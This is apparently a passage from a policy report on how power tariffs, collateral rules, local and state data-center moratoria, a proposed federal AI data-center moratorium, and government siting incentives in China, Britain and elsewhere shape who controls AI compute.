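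The minimum payment hurts most when a site fills slowly. If chips for only 100 MW arrive in the first year, the company still pays $8 million a month, or $80 for each kilowatt it uses instead of $20. Energy consultancy E3's *Large Load Tariff Whitepaper* (2026) also identifies high costs during ramp-up as a drawback of such minimums. Many tariffs reduce this burden with a ramp-up period, which is five years in Evergy's case. A big cloud company can also move chips or customers from another site to fill the building sooner.

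In Ohio, a company's credit rating affects how much collateral it must post to power a data center. The utility AEP Ohio can charge new data centers for up to 85 percent of their contracted capacity. According to the law firm Vorys, it also requires more collateral from companies unless they have ratings of A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's, and cash worth more than ten times the collateral. For $192 million of collateral, a company would need more than $1.92 billion in cash. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta easily qualify, but Oracle, which S&P rated BBB in 2025, would not. The tariff starts at 25 MW, according to *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariff Presentation* (2025), so it can apply to a company with only about 5,000 current accelerators.

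Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed the Ohio settlement, according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026). A counterproposal from technology and manufacturing interests would have applied from 50 MW, lowered the minimum payments and made leaving easier, News From The States reported. Those changes would have helped smaller companies too. The settlement's strict terms may still favor big firms in practice, but Ohio's regulator adopted them to protect other customers. Later in 2025, AEP Ohio reported that data center requests had fallen from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Many of the missing requests were probably speculative, but the totals don't show how many came from serious companies that could not meet the terms.

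### The main deals

The buyers and producers announced the following deals, most of them for nuclear power:

| Date | Buyer | Producer and source | Size and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Microsoft | Brookfield, new renewables in the US and Europe | More than 10.5 GW between 2026 and 2030 |
| September 2024 | Microsoft | Constellation, restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island | 835 MW for 20 years |
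| October 2024 | Google | Kairos Power, new small reactors | 500 MW by 2035 |
| June 2025 | Meta | Constellation, Clinton reactor in Illinois | 1,121 MW for 20 years |
| June 2025 | Amazon | Talen, Susquehanna | 1,920 MW until 2042 |
| July 2025 | Google | Brookfield, hydropower | Up to 3 GW |
| October 2025 | Google | NextEra, restart of a reactor in Iowa | Most of 615 MW for 25 years |
| January 2026 | Meta | Vistra, TerraPower and Oklo, existing and new reactors | Up to 6.6 GW by 2035 |

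How these deals affect competitors depends on whether the plant is already running. A contract for a new plant can add to the total supply, although the small reactors may be finished late or not at all, while a contract for a running plant gives one buyer a claim on output that others might have wanted. Meta's deal with Vistra includes 2,176 MW from running reactors. Adding the Clinton and Susquehanna contracts brings the total to about 5.2 GW, roughly 5 percent of US nuclear capacity. The buyers have taken some of the most attractive plants but are far from controlling the country's nuclear supply.

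### How much do the largest companies hold?

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft dominate the market for corporate clean power. Companies announced deals for 55.9 GW worldwide in 2025, and these four accounted for 49 percent of that capacity, according to BloombergNEF (2026). S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue to dominate corporate renewables contracts in 2025* (2026) gives them a much higher share, 16.8 of 20.4 GW, or 82 percent. S&P's total is less than half of BloombergNEF's, so the two are evidently counting different sets of deals. S&P Global estimates that the four had about 135 GW of clean power under contract worldwide by February 2026.

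But these figures exaggerate large technology companies' control over electricity. These companies sign clean power deals partly to meet climate targets. A small cloud company that simply buys from its utility doesn't appear in the totals, even if it has all the power it needs. A gigawatt of solar capacity also produces far less electricity over a year than a gigawatt of nuclear.

Ownership of chips is a better measure of who controls AI capacity. Those four and Oracle own about 71 percent of the world's AI compute, but the companies that use it are partly different:

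| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These estimates come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest ran other work, such as recommendation systems and smaller companies' models. The developers' share could change quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a combined 20 percent and grew a third faster than the world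 total each year, they would use about 80 percent within five years.

### From the power plant to the AI company

OpenAI and Anthropic depend on a chain of other companies for compute. A utility or power producer sells electricity to a data center operator, which may be a cloud company with its own chips or a landlord that supplies only the building. The AI developer rents from one or both. If any of these companies fails or withdraws, the developer can lose compute.

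Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows that it owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. All three have invested in Anthropic and sell AI products that compete with its own. According to Forlini, the filing warns investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders.

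Anthropic also rents computing capacity from SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that either side can end those deals on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for the first one. The first deal could therefore end before the capacity meant to replace it is ready. At full delivery, Anthropic pays SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month. SpaceX would lose that income by ending the deals, but it could then use the chips to train its own models.

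To rely less on competitors, Anthropic has begun leasing chips and placing them in buildings that other companies operate for it. This involves it more directly in power contracts. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's power and data center arrangements run for 20 years, with no cap on the fuel costs it must cover, while its chip leases from Broadcom run for five. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data center landlord's power contract. It would still have to pay for the electricity if demand fell, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that its customers can mostly leave whenever they like.

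OpenAI's position is similar, though it has published less about its contracts. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally by the small tracker AIStockWire, lists $730 billion of OpenAI commitments, including about $300 billion to Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft. The tally counts optional amounts, so OpenAI may never spend that much. Oracle also depends on OpenAI, which accounts for Oracle's entire total in the tally. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would have to find another tenant for several gigawatts of capacity.

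### Can newcomers still get power?

Newcomers have obtained a lot of power since 2023. xAI, founded that year, was running its first Colossus data center in 2024, and its Colossus 2 is now the largest in the world. CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency miner, had contracts for 2.9 GW of power by September 2025 while rated below investment grade. Some of the largest companies rent from such firms. Meta has a deal with CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents compute from specialist clouds to resell to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

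Many newcomers enter the market by relying on a stronger company's credit. In 2025, Google guaranteed $3.2 billion of obligations for Fluidstack, a young cloud company leasing a New York site from the bitcoin miner TeraWulf. In return, Google received the right to buy about 14 percent of TeraWulf. Banks can also provide backing. Forkast reports that J.P. Morgan provided a $1.3 billion letter of credit for Volta, one of Anthropic's suppliers in Europe, when Volta was seven months old. Such support lets small operators sign large contracts, but an incumbent that provides it may end up owning part of the business.

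Chips cost much more than power guarantees. A 500 MW site holds roughly 100,000 accelerators, which would cost $4 billion at an assumed $40,000 each, about 20 times the collateral in the Kansas example. Large buyers also have an advantage in buying chips, since four or five customers provide about half of Nvidia's data center revenue, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic commits to data centers before chips because they take longer to secure and account for less of the total cost. Small companies are therefore usually limited by money, while rich ones are more likely to be limited by electricity. Anthropic is one of the rich ones, and it agreed to spend $3.4 billion on 1.7 GW of gas generators (Hong 2026, *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*).

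Power contracts favor companies with strong credit, and longer contracts favor them more. But the evidence doesn't show that these contracts are the main reason a few companies own most AI compute. Those companies would still have most of the chips if every utility dropped its collateral rules.

### Public compute and other remedies

Governments can build or pay for **public compute**, computing capacity that researchers and small firms can use free or at a low price. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 NVIDIA chips, each roughly equal to an H100. OpenAI used more than 300 times as much compute at the end of that year. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource pilot has given researchers access to computers since 2024, but part of that capacity comes from companies such as Microsoft and NVIDIA. Public compute on this scale lets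 universities study AI and test published models, but it isn't enough to train a competitor to the leading models.

In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Each would need around 500 MW if it used current NVIDIA accelerators. A government-backed project can meet any utility's credit test, but in Germany it could still wait up to seven years for a grid connection unless officials moved it ahead of other projects.

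**Reserved capacity** would instead set aside part of a private site for small firms. Biden's order on federal land asked companies to plan for this but set no minimum. Five percent of a 500 MW site would be 25 MW, or about 5,000 accelerators, enough for serious research or training a modest model. The price of this capacity would matter as much as the amount. India's government has subsidized access to more than 38,000 GPUs from private providers, which helps startups without requiring them to sign a power contract.

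Utilities could also ask small companies for less collateral. Ramirez, who testified in Missouri for the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, recommended basing collateral requirements on risk. But young companies are often riskier. In the Kansas example, the collateral covers only two of the 12 years of minimum payments, and reducing it would leave other customers with more of the loss if the company failed. A government that wanted more competition could guarantee the contract, so that taxpayers rather than electricity customers would bear that risk.

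Competition authorities have reviewed partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, but they focused on investments and cloud services, not electricity. In a January 2025 report, US Federal Trade Commission staff found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had each required the developer they invested in, OpenAI or Anthropic, to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud services. The staff warned that such partnerships could limit other developers' access to computing. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority looked at the same three partnerships in 2024 and 2025 and decided that none qualified for a merger investigation. A 20-year contract for a power plant's entire output can give the buyer much of the benefit of owning the plant, but it normally avoids merger review because the plant's ownership doesn't change.

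## What happens when towns and states refuse data centers?

A company with excellent credit and a signed power contract still can't build if the town refuses. By July 2026, more than 100 American local governments had adopted moratoria (temporary stops on new permits or construction), according to the law firm Linklaters. That month, New York became the first state to pause permits for the largest data centers. These governments worried mostly about electricity bills, water and noise, and few were trying to influence AI. Their refusals therefore delayed AI companies and cost them money, but didn't require them to change their AI.

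### How a town can refuse

A town's most lasting tool is its zoning code, which it can use to remove data centers from the list of permitted uses, cap their size, or require a hearing and a conditional permit for each one. It can also decline to rezone the farmland a developer wants. A moratorium is quicker, and it sometimes leads to permanent rules. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those above 12,500 square feet. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* recommends Groton's example to other towns.

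States can also withdraw tax breaks, which makes a site less attractive without forbidding it. Thirty-eight states offer data centers tax incentives, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that losing typical state tax breaks costs a developer about as much as a seven-month delay. A rich company could absorb that cost and build anyway, but it couldn't build where data centers are banned.

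Local governments have only the powers their state gives them. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* explains how much these powers vary by state. New Hampshire, Oregon and Minnesota have statutes that expressly allow moratoria, and Minnesota's limits them to a year. In New York and Louisiana, a town can rely on its general power to protect health and welfare to impose one. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2001, ruling that the power to write a zoning ordinance doesn't necessarily include the power to suspend one.

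Even where moratoria are legal, a town usually has to set an end date and show that it needs the time to study the problem or write new rules. Ypsilanti, Michigan, gave itself 60 days, and Harvey County, Kansas, gave itself almost three years. The town also needs a valid public purpose, such as protecting health, the environment or infrastructure. A town that announced it wanted to slow down AI would give the developer an argument in court, because that aim has no obvious connection to land use.

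The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution also limits building bans. It requires compensation when a government takes private property, and a ban can sometimes count as a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month moratorium was not automatically a taking. Courts weigh how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and what kind of action the government took. Towns therefore reduce their legal risk by keeping a moratorium short and exempting applications they have already received, but that exemption lets the projects that alarmed residents go ahead.

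Residents who want to overrule their council face obstacles too. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* records that a Missouri judge barred a referendum on tax incentives for a data center in Independence. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land.

### New York's pause

On June 4, 2026, New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, as Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* reports. Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign it and instead issued the narrower Executive Order 62 on July 14.

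The order requires the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to pause discretionary permits, which officials have room to refuse, for building or expanding data centers that can draw 50 MW or more. Applications that the department had declared complete before July 14 can go ahead. The rest must wait until the Department of Public Service finishes a statewide study of data centers' effects on energy, water, air, noise and disadvantaged communities. The governor's office said this could take up to a year, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. But the pause has no fixed end date, and Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the wait as indefinite.

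Developers have several ways around the pause. The order doesn't affect local permits, so a project that needs no discretionary state permit can continue. A developer may be able to design a site that needs only routine state approvals, such as registrations. Davis Polk also advises clients to consider keeping sites below 50 MW. A 49 MW site could still run nearly 10,000 of NVIDIA's current accelerators.

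The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. It also specifically exempts Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that provides computing power to university researchers. New York is therefore delaying large commercial sites while letting its public AI capacity grow. This gives the state some influence over who can add compute. But the exemption depends on the kind of institution, not on what it trains, so a university could build a large site for a project that a company would have to postpone.

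The legislature's bill is stricter in most respects. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), another law firm's briefing, compares the two:

| | Executive Order 62 | Responsible Data Center Development Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sites paused | 50 MW or more | 20 MW or more |
| Length | Until the state study is finished | One year |
| Projects that can continue | Those with complete applications before July 14 | Those already under construction when the law takes effect |
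| Lasting duties | None yet; agencies are to propose them | Renewable energy and labor rules from 5 MW; programs for host communities; public hearings |
| Empire AI | Exempt | Exempt |

The bill would also create separate electricity and water rates for large data centers. A data center that stayed under the bill's 20 MW threshold could run only about 4,000 current accelerators.

As of December 2, the bill had not yet reached Hochul, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026). In July, the Rockland County Business Journal predicted that she would probably veto it because of her own order. She could also negotiate changes. JD Supra's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill* reports that she did so in 2025 with the RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced AI models that also passed in June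 and reached her only in December. New York regulates AI models through the RAISE Act, which applies to their developers, and neither the order nor the data center bill adds conditions on models.

### The November 2026 votes

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers. They chose the more restrictive option in 40, according to Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks elections. Ballotpedia's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures limiting or opposing data centers, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoria. They rejected 13 measures that would have allowed or supported data centers. In the remaining measure, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a review requirement for large developments.

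CNBC also counted 41 measures, but described them all as restrictions in the passage quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). News From The States' *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026) cites a tracker by the firm Redbud Consulting that showed 33 restrictive measures passed or leading late on election night, with results pending for roughly a dozen others. That suggests a total of about 45 rather than 41, perhaps because Redbud used different criteria for including measures.

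The 40 results overstate how much changed, because nine were advisory votes and four others rejected rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio, apparently all for one proposed $6 billion data center. Questions also tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized, so these towns aren't a representative sample. A Bowling Green State University poll, which is better evidence of general opinion, found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

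Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 MW. Grove City instead now requires a public vote on any development above 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day. A developer there has to persuade a majority of voters as well as the council.

More restrictions followed within days. On November 10, Boise, Idaho, paused what its mayor called "mega data centers," although nobody had applied to build one. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to June 2027. Memphis, where Colossus 2 is already running, had passed a 135-day pause in October after its council split 6–6 on an 18-month one, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

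### State legislatures change direction

States that once competed for data centers are now more likely to restrict them. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) compares 308 state bills from earlier years with 473 from 2026. The share that created or increased incentives fell from 32 percent to 11 percent. Almost 90 percent of the 2026 bills sought to limit or investigate the problems data centers cause, or at least reflected less enthusiasm for the centers. Bernard tracks legislation for Halt the Harm Network, an environmental justice group with an interest in showing growing opposition, but the drop in incentive bills is too large to come from a few debatable classifications.

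By the end of July 2026, legislatures had adopted only 47 of these bills, about a tenth. Of those, 16 imposed new regulations, nine cut existing incentives and 12 required data collection or a study. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium before New York's did, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. She said she would have signed it if it had exempted one data center that already had approval.

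### How much capacity has opposition stopped?

The most cited figure is an estimate that local opposition blocked or delayed data center projects worth $156 billion in 2025. The Regulatory Review reports it without giving a method or separating canceled projects from delayed ones. Both sides have reason to prefer a high number, since opponents can use it to show that they win and developers to persuade states to overrule towns.

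The $156 billion in announced projects represents about 3 GW of capacity if a gigawatt costs $50 billion including chips, or 13 GW if the developers counted only buildings and electrical equipment, at perhaps $12 billion per gigawatt. Either would be large, but the total also includes some projects that would have failed anyway and some that found another site, so it doesn't show how much capacity was lost because of local refusals.

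The closest available upper limit on what New York's pause could affect is the state's queue for grid connections, which held nearly 12 GW of data center requests in May 2026. If that queue shrank as much as AEP Ohio's did under stricter terms, about 5 GW would remain. Some of those projects are smaller than 50 MW or already had complete applications, and others would not have started building within a year. Nobody has shown that local refusals have reduced the total amount of AI compute.

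### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

One federal proposal would stop data center construction because of concerns about AI itself. Senator Bernie Sanders announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in early 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors. Neither chamber has passed it.

The bill counts a site as an AI data center if companies use it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 MW and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or cools its hardware with liquid. An inspector could apply this second test without knowing what the computers do. Ordinary racks use well under 20 kilowatts and current AI racks use far more, so the test separates most conventional data centers from AI ones. But it would also cover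 a large supercomputer for weather forecasting, and unlike New York's order, the bill has no exemption for research. Connected sites under common control count as one, so a company can't avoid the 20 MW threshold by dividing a campus into smaller sites.

No one could build or upgrade an AI data center, or continue work already under way, until Congress passed laws that ensure three things:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, to make sure they are safe and don't threaten workers, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
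- Workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies prevent it from displacing their jobs.
- New data centers don't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They must create union jobs, and affected communities can reject them.

One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly, so Congress would decide when it had done enough. This avoids a dispute over whether, for example, a tax on AI profits shares enough of the gains.

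The bill would also ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. Probably no country has laws that cover every condition on the list, so at first the ban would apply almost everywhere. The ban is meant to keep companies from moving abroad to build data centers they can't build at home. American chipmakers supply nearly all the accelerators that cloud companies rent out, so the ban would leave developers few good alternatives. But most of those chips are made in Taiwan, so the government would have to extend the ban to foreign-made products that use American technology.

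State and local action have very different motives. Bernard found that concerns about AI as a product motivate some local activists but are almost absent from state bills. When Hochul signed her order, she said "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" and also mentioned water and noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*).

Congress has been more willing to act on electricity bills than on AI. By September, the House had overwhelmingly passed a measure requiring state regulators to consider making data centers pay for the power they use (News From The States, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026). But on September 30, Senate Democrats blocked a Republican bill on data centers' energy costs (Sivak and Merino, *Dems deny GOP a midterm win by blocking Husted data center bill*, 2026).

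### Could refusal give leverage over AI?

Refusing a data center gives a government leverage over AI only if the company, or lawmakers it pressures, can end the refusal by changing something about AI. Defiance's 25 MW ban doesn't provide that leverage, because it would still apply to a developer that promised to have its models tested.

Some AI safety advocates favor a halt because leading models need huge data centers, so stopping construction slows training, according to Debate Arguments, a newsletter that prepares cases for and against public policies. The Sanders bill would halt construction but also offers a way to resume it. If the estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues scales up, a year's delay would cost a 1 GW project about $5.5 billion, so developers might well accept federal approval of their products in exchange for permission to build. But they would have just as much reason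 to lobby for repeal, and a later Congress could lift the moratorium without passing any safety law.

The libertarian Cato Institute calls a construction moratorium a "misguided policy sledgehammer" that could derail innovation and leave disputes over resources unsolved. Megawatt limits are blunt because they treat storing hospital records and training a dangerous model alike. Exemptions help, such as New York's for medical care, and so does using rack power to define which data centers are covered. But no physical test can distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one, so a moratorium that targets AI will always stop a lot of harmless work.

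A halt could also protect the companies that already have compute. A newcomer that couldn't build would have to rent from an existing owner, and five companies own most of the compute. AI would still improve during a halt, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, after a one-year halt the same chips could do what would have taken 2.8 times as many at the start.

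The Sanders bill partly addresses this by stopping upgrades too, but it doesn't define "upgrade". If installing new chips counts as an upgrade, the largest companies' advantage would shrink as their equipment aged. If it doesn't, they could keep adding compute within the same buildings while newcomers waited. Local moratoria mostly leave existing sites alone. DeKalb County, Georgia, for example, expressly allowed existing sites to keep operating.

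Some critics share the concern about AI but think a pause distracts from governing it. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, calls blocking data centers a tempting shortcut and argues that the harder task is democratic oversight of how AI develops. Turner Lee and West argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, published by the Brookings Institution, that a pause is useful only if governments also gather data and make companies more transparent.

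Supporters of the federal bill can reply that it makes oversight a condition of further construction. This argument works for the bill but not for most local moratoria, which give officials time to study water and noise. Even the bill's oversight would be incomplete, because its quarterly reports would cover each site's finances, water, energy, emissions and wages, but not which models it trains or who its customers are.

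Other countries are a harder problem. The bill quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, as supporting a pause or slowdown if other countries joined in, but its moratorium would begin without waiting for other countries. The export ban would put pressure on countries that rely on American chips, but China, which makes some of its own, could keep building data centers.

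A national halt would at least keep developers from getting around a local refusal by building elsewhere in the country. *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group that favors a pause, cites a project that moved just across the state line after it met opposition in Memphis.

### Who can overrule a refusal?

A state can overrule a town fairly easily, because the town's zoning powers come from the state. West Virginia has barred counties and cities from limiting large data center projects "in any way", citing competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks. Other states have set deadlines for local decisions or narrowed the grounds for refusing a permit.

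de Boer (2026), in *State Intervention in Local Zoning*, proposes a milder version modeled on housing law. Towns would keep their zoning powers, but the state would require them to follow set procedures and judge projects by objective standards. A town could then enforce a noise limit it had published in advance, but it would have trouble rejecting a project that met the limit just because residents disliked it. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026), from a libertarian magazine, doubts that states will come to the industry's rescue as they did for housing, because data centers are so unpopular. State legislators answer to many of the same voters who passed the local bans.

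The federal government can already avoid local zoning on some of its own land. On private land, Congress could probably limit towns' reasons for refusing a data center, as it has for cell towers. Since 1996, towns haven't been able to reject a tower over radio emissions that meet federal standards. AI Now wants any federal moratorium to include a clause that protects stricter state and local rules.

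The Trump administration has so far left local siting rules mostly alone. A December 2025 executive order called for a federal law to override state AI laws, but said that state laws on data centers should be exempt. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, objects that this exemption is narrow, according to The Regulatory Review. The order also tells agencies to look for funding they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws", and this provision does not exempt data center rules. A state that pauses construction to protect its water supply is unlikely to be affected by a law aimed at AI rules. But if a state approved a data center only if the tenant let officials test its models, the administration could call that an AI law and try to withhold federal money.

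## How do governments steer AI capacity to chosen places and users?

While American towns were voting against data centers, governments in Asia, Europe and Latin America were offering developers incentives such as cheap electricity, an early grid connection or permission to build. In return, these governments set conditions on where the data center stands, how it uses energy, whose chips it runs, who owns it or whom it serves. Biden made a similar offer in his order on federal land, but Trump revoked the order before any developer had to respond.

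Such offers can pay companies for data centers they already planned to build. Suppose building in a remote province costs a company $50 million more than building near its customers in the city, and the government offers $30 million to anyone who builds in the province. The offer is too small to move that company, but a company that already planned to build in the province still collects the $30 million, and the government counts its data center as a success. The number of data centers in the province therefore doesn't show whether the offer worked.

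| Policy | What it steers | What the government offers | Who qualifies | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, "East Data, West Computing" | Place | Cheap power and local subsidies | Data centers in eight hubs | Many data centers, some of them mostly idle |
| China, electricity discounts | Chip supplier | Up to half off the power bill | Large data centers with Chinese chips | No published count of recipients |
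| Singapore, competitive call | Energy use | Permission to build | Winners on efficiency, green energy and economic value | 200 MW allocated in August, none of it built |
| United Kingdom, AI Growth Zones | Place | Grid priority, planning help, cheaper power from 2027 | Sites that can support 500 MW | Five zones; construction under way in Lanarkshire |
| EU, Cloud and AI Development Act | Place and owner | Easier permits; public contracts | Data centers in chosen zones; cloud services that pass an audit | Still a proposal |
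| EU, AI gigafactories | Place and user | Public funding | Groups that bid to build one | No construction by June |
| Brazil, Redata | User | Tax relief on equipment | Operators that reserve 10 percent of capacity for the domestic market | Original measure lapsed in February |

### China's western hubs

China has made the largest attempt to choose where data centers go. The government named its plan in 2021, according to The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026), and its economic planning agency mapped out eight hubs the next year. ChinaTalk's *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake* reports that about 80 percent of the country's compute was then in the east and 70 percent of its renewable energy in the west. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* explains that inland data centers are meant to take work that can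 wait, such as backups and offline analysis, while the east keeps services that must respond instantly.

Only four of the eight hubs are remote: Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia. Three others cover the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and the last covers Chengdu and Chongqing, the biggest cities in western China. A company could therefore build in a hub just outside Beijing. A government research institute's 2025 ranking of provinces put Hebei, which surrounds Beijing, first, followed by the coastal provinces of Guangdong and Jiangsu, then Guizhou and Inner Mongolia.

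ChinaTalk concludes that the plan mostly pushed data centers to the outskirts of rich eastern cities. But two provinces with few customers of their own rank as high as fourth and fifth, so the hubs, or the cheap power that came with them, probably attracted some capacity.

Cities in western China had more trouble attracting customers than getting data centers built. *Oceans of data lift all boats*, from MERICS, a German research institute on China, reports that data centers in Zhongwei, a city in Ningxia, were already two-thirds idle in 2021. A state-run newspaper later described an AI computing center more than 20 kilometers outside a western city. It had filled fewer than half of its racks, and its installed servers ran at less than 30 percent of capacity, so less than 15 percent of the planned capacity was in use. *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, published in The Strategist by an Australian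 security think tank, reports utilization as low as 20 to 30 percent at some western sites. These are bad cases that drew attention, so they don't show the average for the west.

One reason is that planners overestimated the importance of cheap electricity. They justified the plan by saying electricity can make up 70 percent of a data center's operating costs, but those costs exclude the chips and the building. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that electricity is only about 5 percent of the total three-year cost of a 400 MW facility. Some western and northern regions offered power at about 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with more than 0.6 yuan elsewhere, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Tech Giants Struggle to Power AI Data Center Boom* (2025). A 40 percent discount on electricity would therefore reduce the total cost by about 2 percent. A company could easily lose more than that if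 it couldn't find engineers or if its customers refused to send their data so far. The subsidies were also unreliable, since Inner Mongolia withdrew its own in 2022.

The plan seems to have influenced provincial officials more than technology companies. Shaanxi, which is not a hub, built 22 large data centers in the hope of becoming one. President Xi Jinping eventually asked local leaders whether every province really had to develop AI and computing power. The central government has since restated that data centers should run at 60 percent of capacity or higher, and has ruled out new large ones in cities where existing sites run below 50 percent.

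Residents near the data centers in Guizhou have still gained from them. One told The Star that the centers had brought a main road and jobs close to home, so villagers no longer had to leave to find work. These benefits of the siting policy don't depend on how busy the servers are.

### Britain's AI Growth Zones

The British government announced AI Growth Zones in January 2025 to bring data centers to places with land and power. Applicants have to show that a site can support at least 500 MW, according to Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests*. There are five zones: Culham in Oxfordshire, one in the North East of England, two in Wales and one in Lanarkshire, Scotland.

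DSIT's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), a policy paper from the technology ministry, sets out what they receive:

- **Grid:** When another project drops out of the connection queue, a zone can get its capacity. The network can also hold future capacity for a zone at a particular connection point. The government is looking for ways to let developers build their own high-voltage lines.
- **Planning:** National policy is to give "significant weight" to the zones, and ministers can take over a decision from a local council.
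- **Price:** From April 2027, a 500 MW data center would pay up to £24 less per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 less in Cumbria and £14 less in the North East. Scotland often has more wind power than its lines can carry south, so a data center there can reduce the cost of managing the surplus.
- **Local revenue:** English councils can keep all the growth in business property taxes from a zone for 25 years, perhaps £5–10 million a year per site.

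The discount is a sensible way to influence where data centers are built, because it is largest where extra demand helps the grid most. The government hasn't asked the companies for much in return. The paper sets no limits on who may own the data centers, whose chips they use or what they compute.

Any effect of the zones is hard to see so far. South Oxfordshire, which includes Culham, granted one relevant planning permission in 2025, after five in 2024 and eight in 2023. North Tyneside, in the North East zone, granted ten, up from four, but many of those projects had entered the planning system before the government created the zone. Permissions are an imperfect measure, since one permission can cover a huge campus and developers may prepare for years before they apply.

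The North East zone is the best example of a government rewarding a project that already existed. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that ten large data centers there received planning permission in March 2025, six months before the government announced the zone. The government also said the zone was set to attract up to £20 billion. In reply to a freedom of information request, it explained that this was an estimate of the additional investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, not money anyone had committed.

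The request came from the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption. EuropeanPowell, a blogger critical of the zones, advised on the group's report, *Zoned Out*. *Zoned Out* also finds that 84 percent of ministers' stakeholder meetings on data centers between July 2024 and June 2026 were with businesses or their trade associations. The group isn't neutral, since it wants a moratorium on new data centers, but the high share of meetings with business may help explain why the zones offer companies so much and require so little of them.

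Officials in other countries choose zones in the same way. The United States created Opportunity Zones to bring investment to poor areas through tax breaks. *CRE Development Potential and the Selection of Opportunity Zones* (Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein, 2026) found from records of individual commercial construction projects that state governors favored areas where developers were already planning to build. An official who wants a zone to look successful has good reason to choose such an area.

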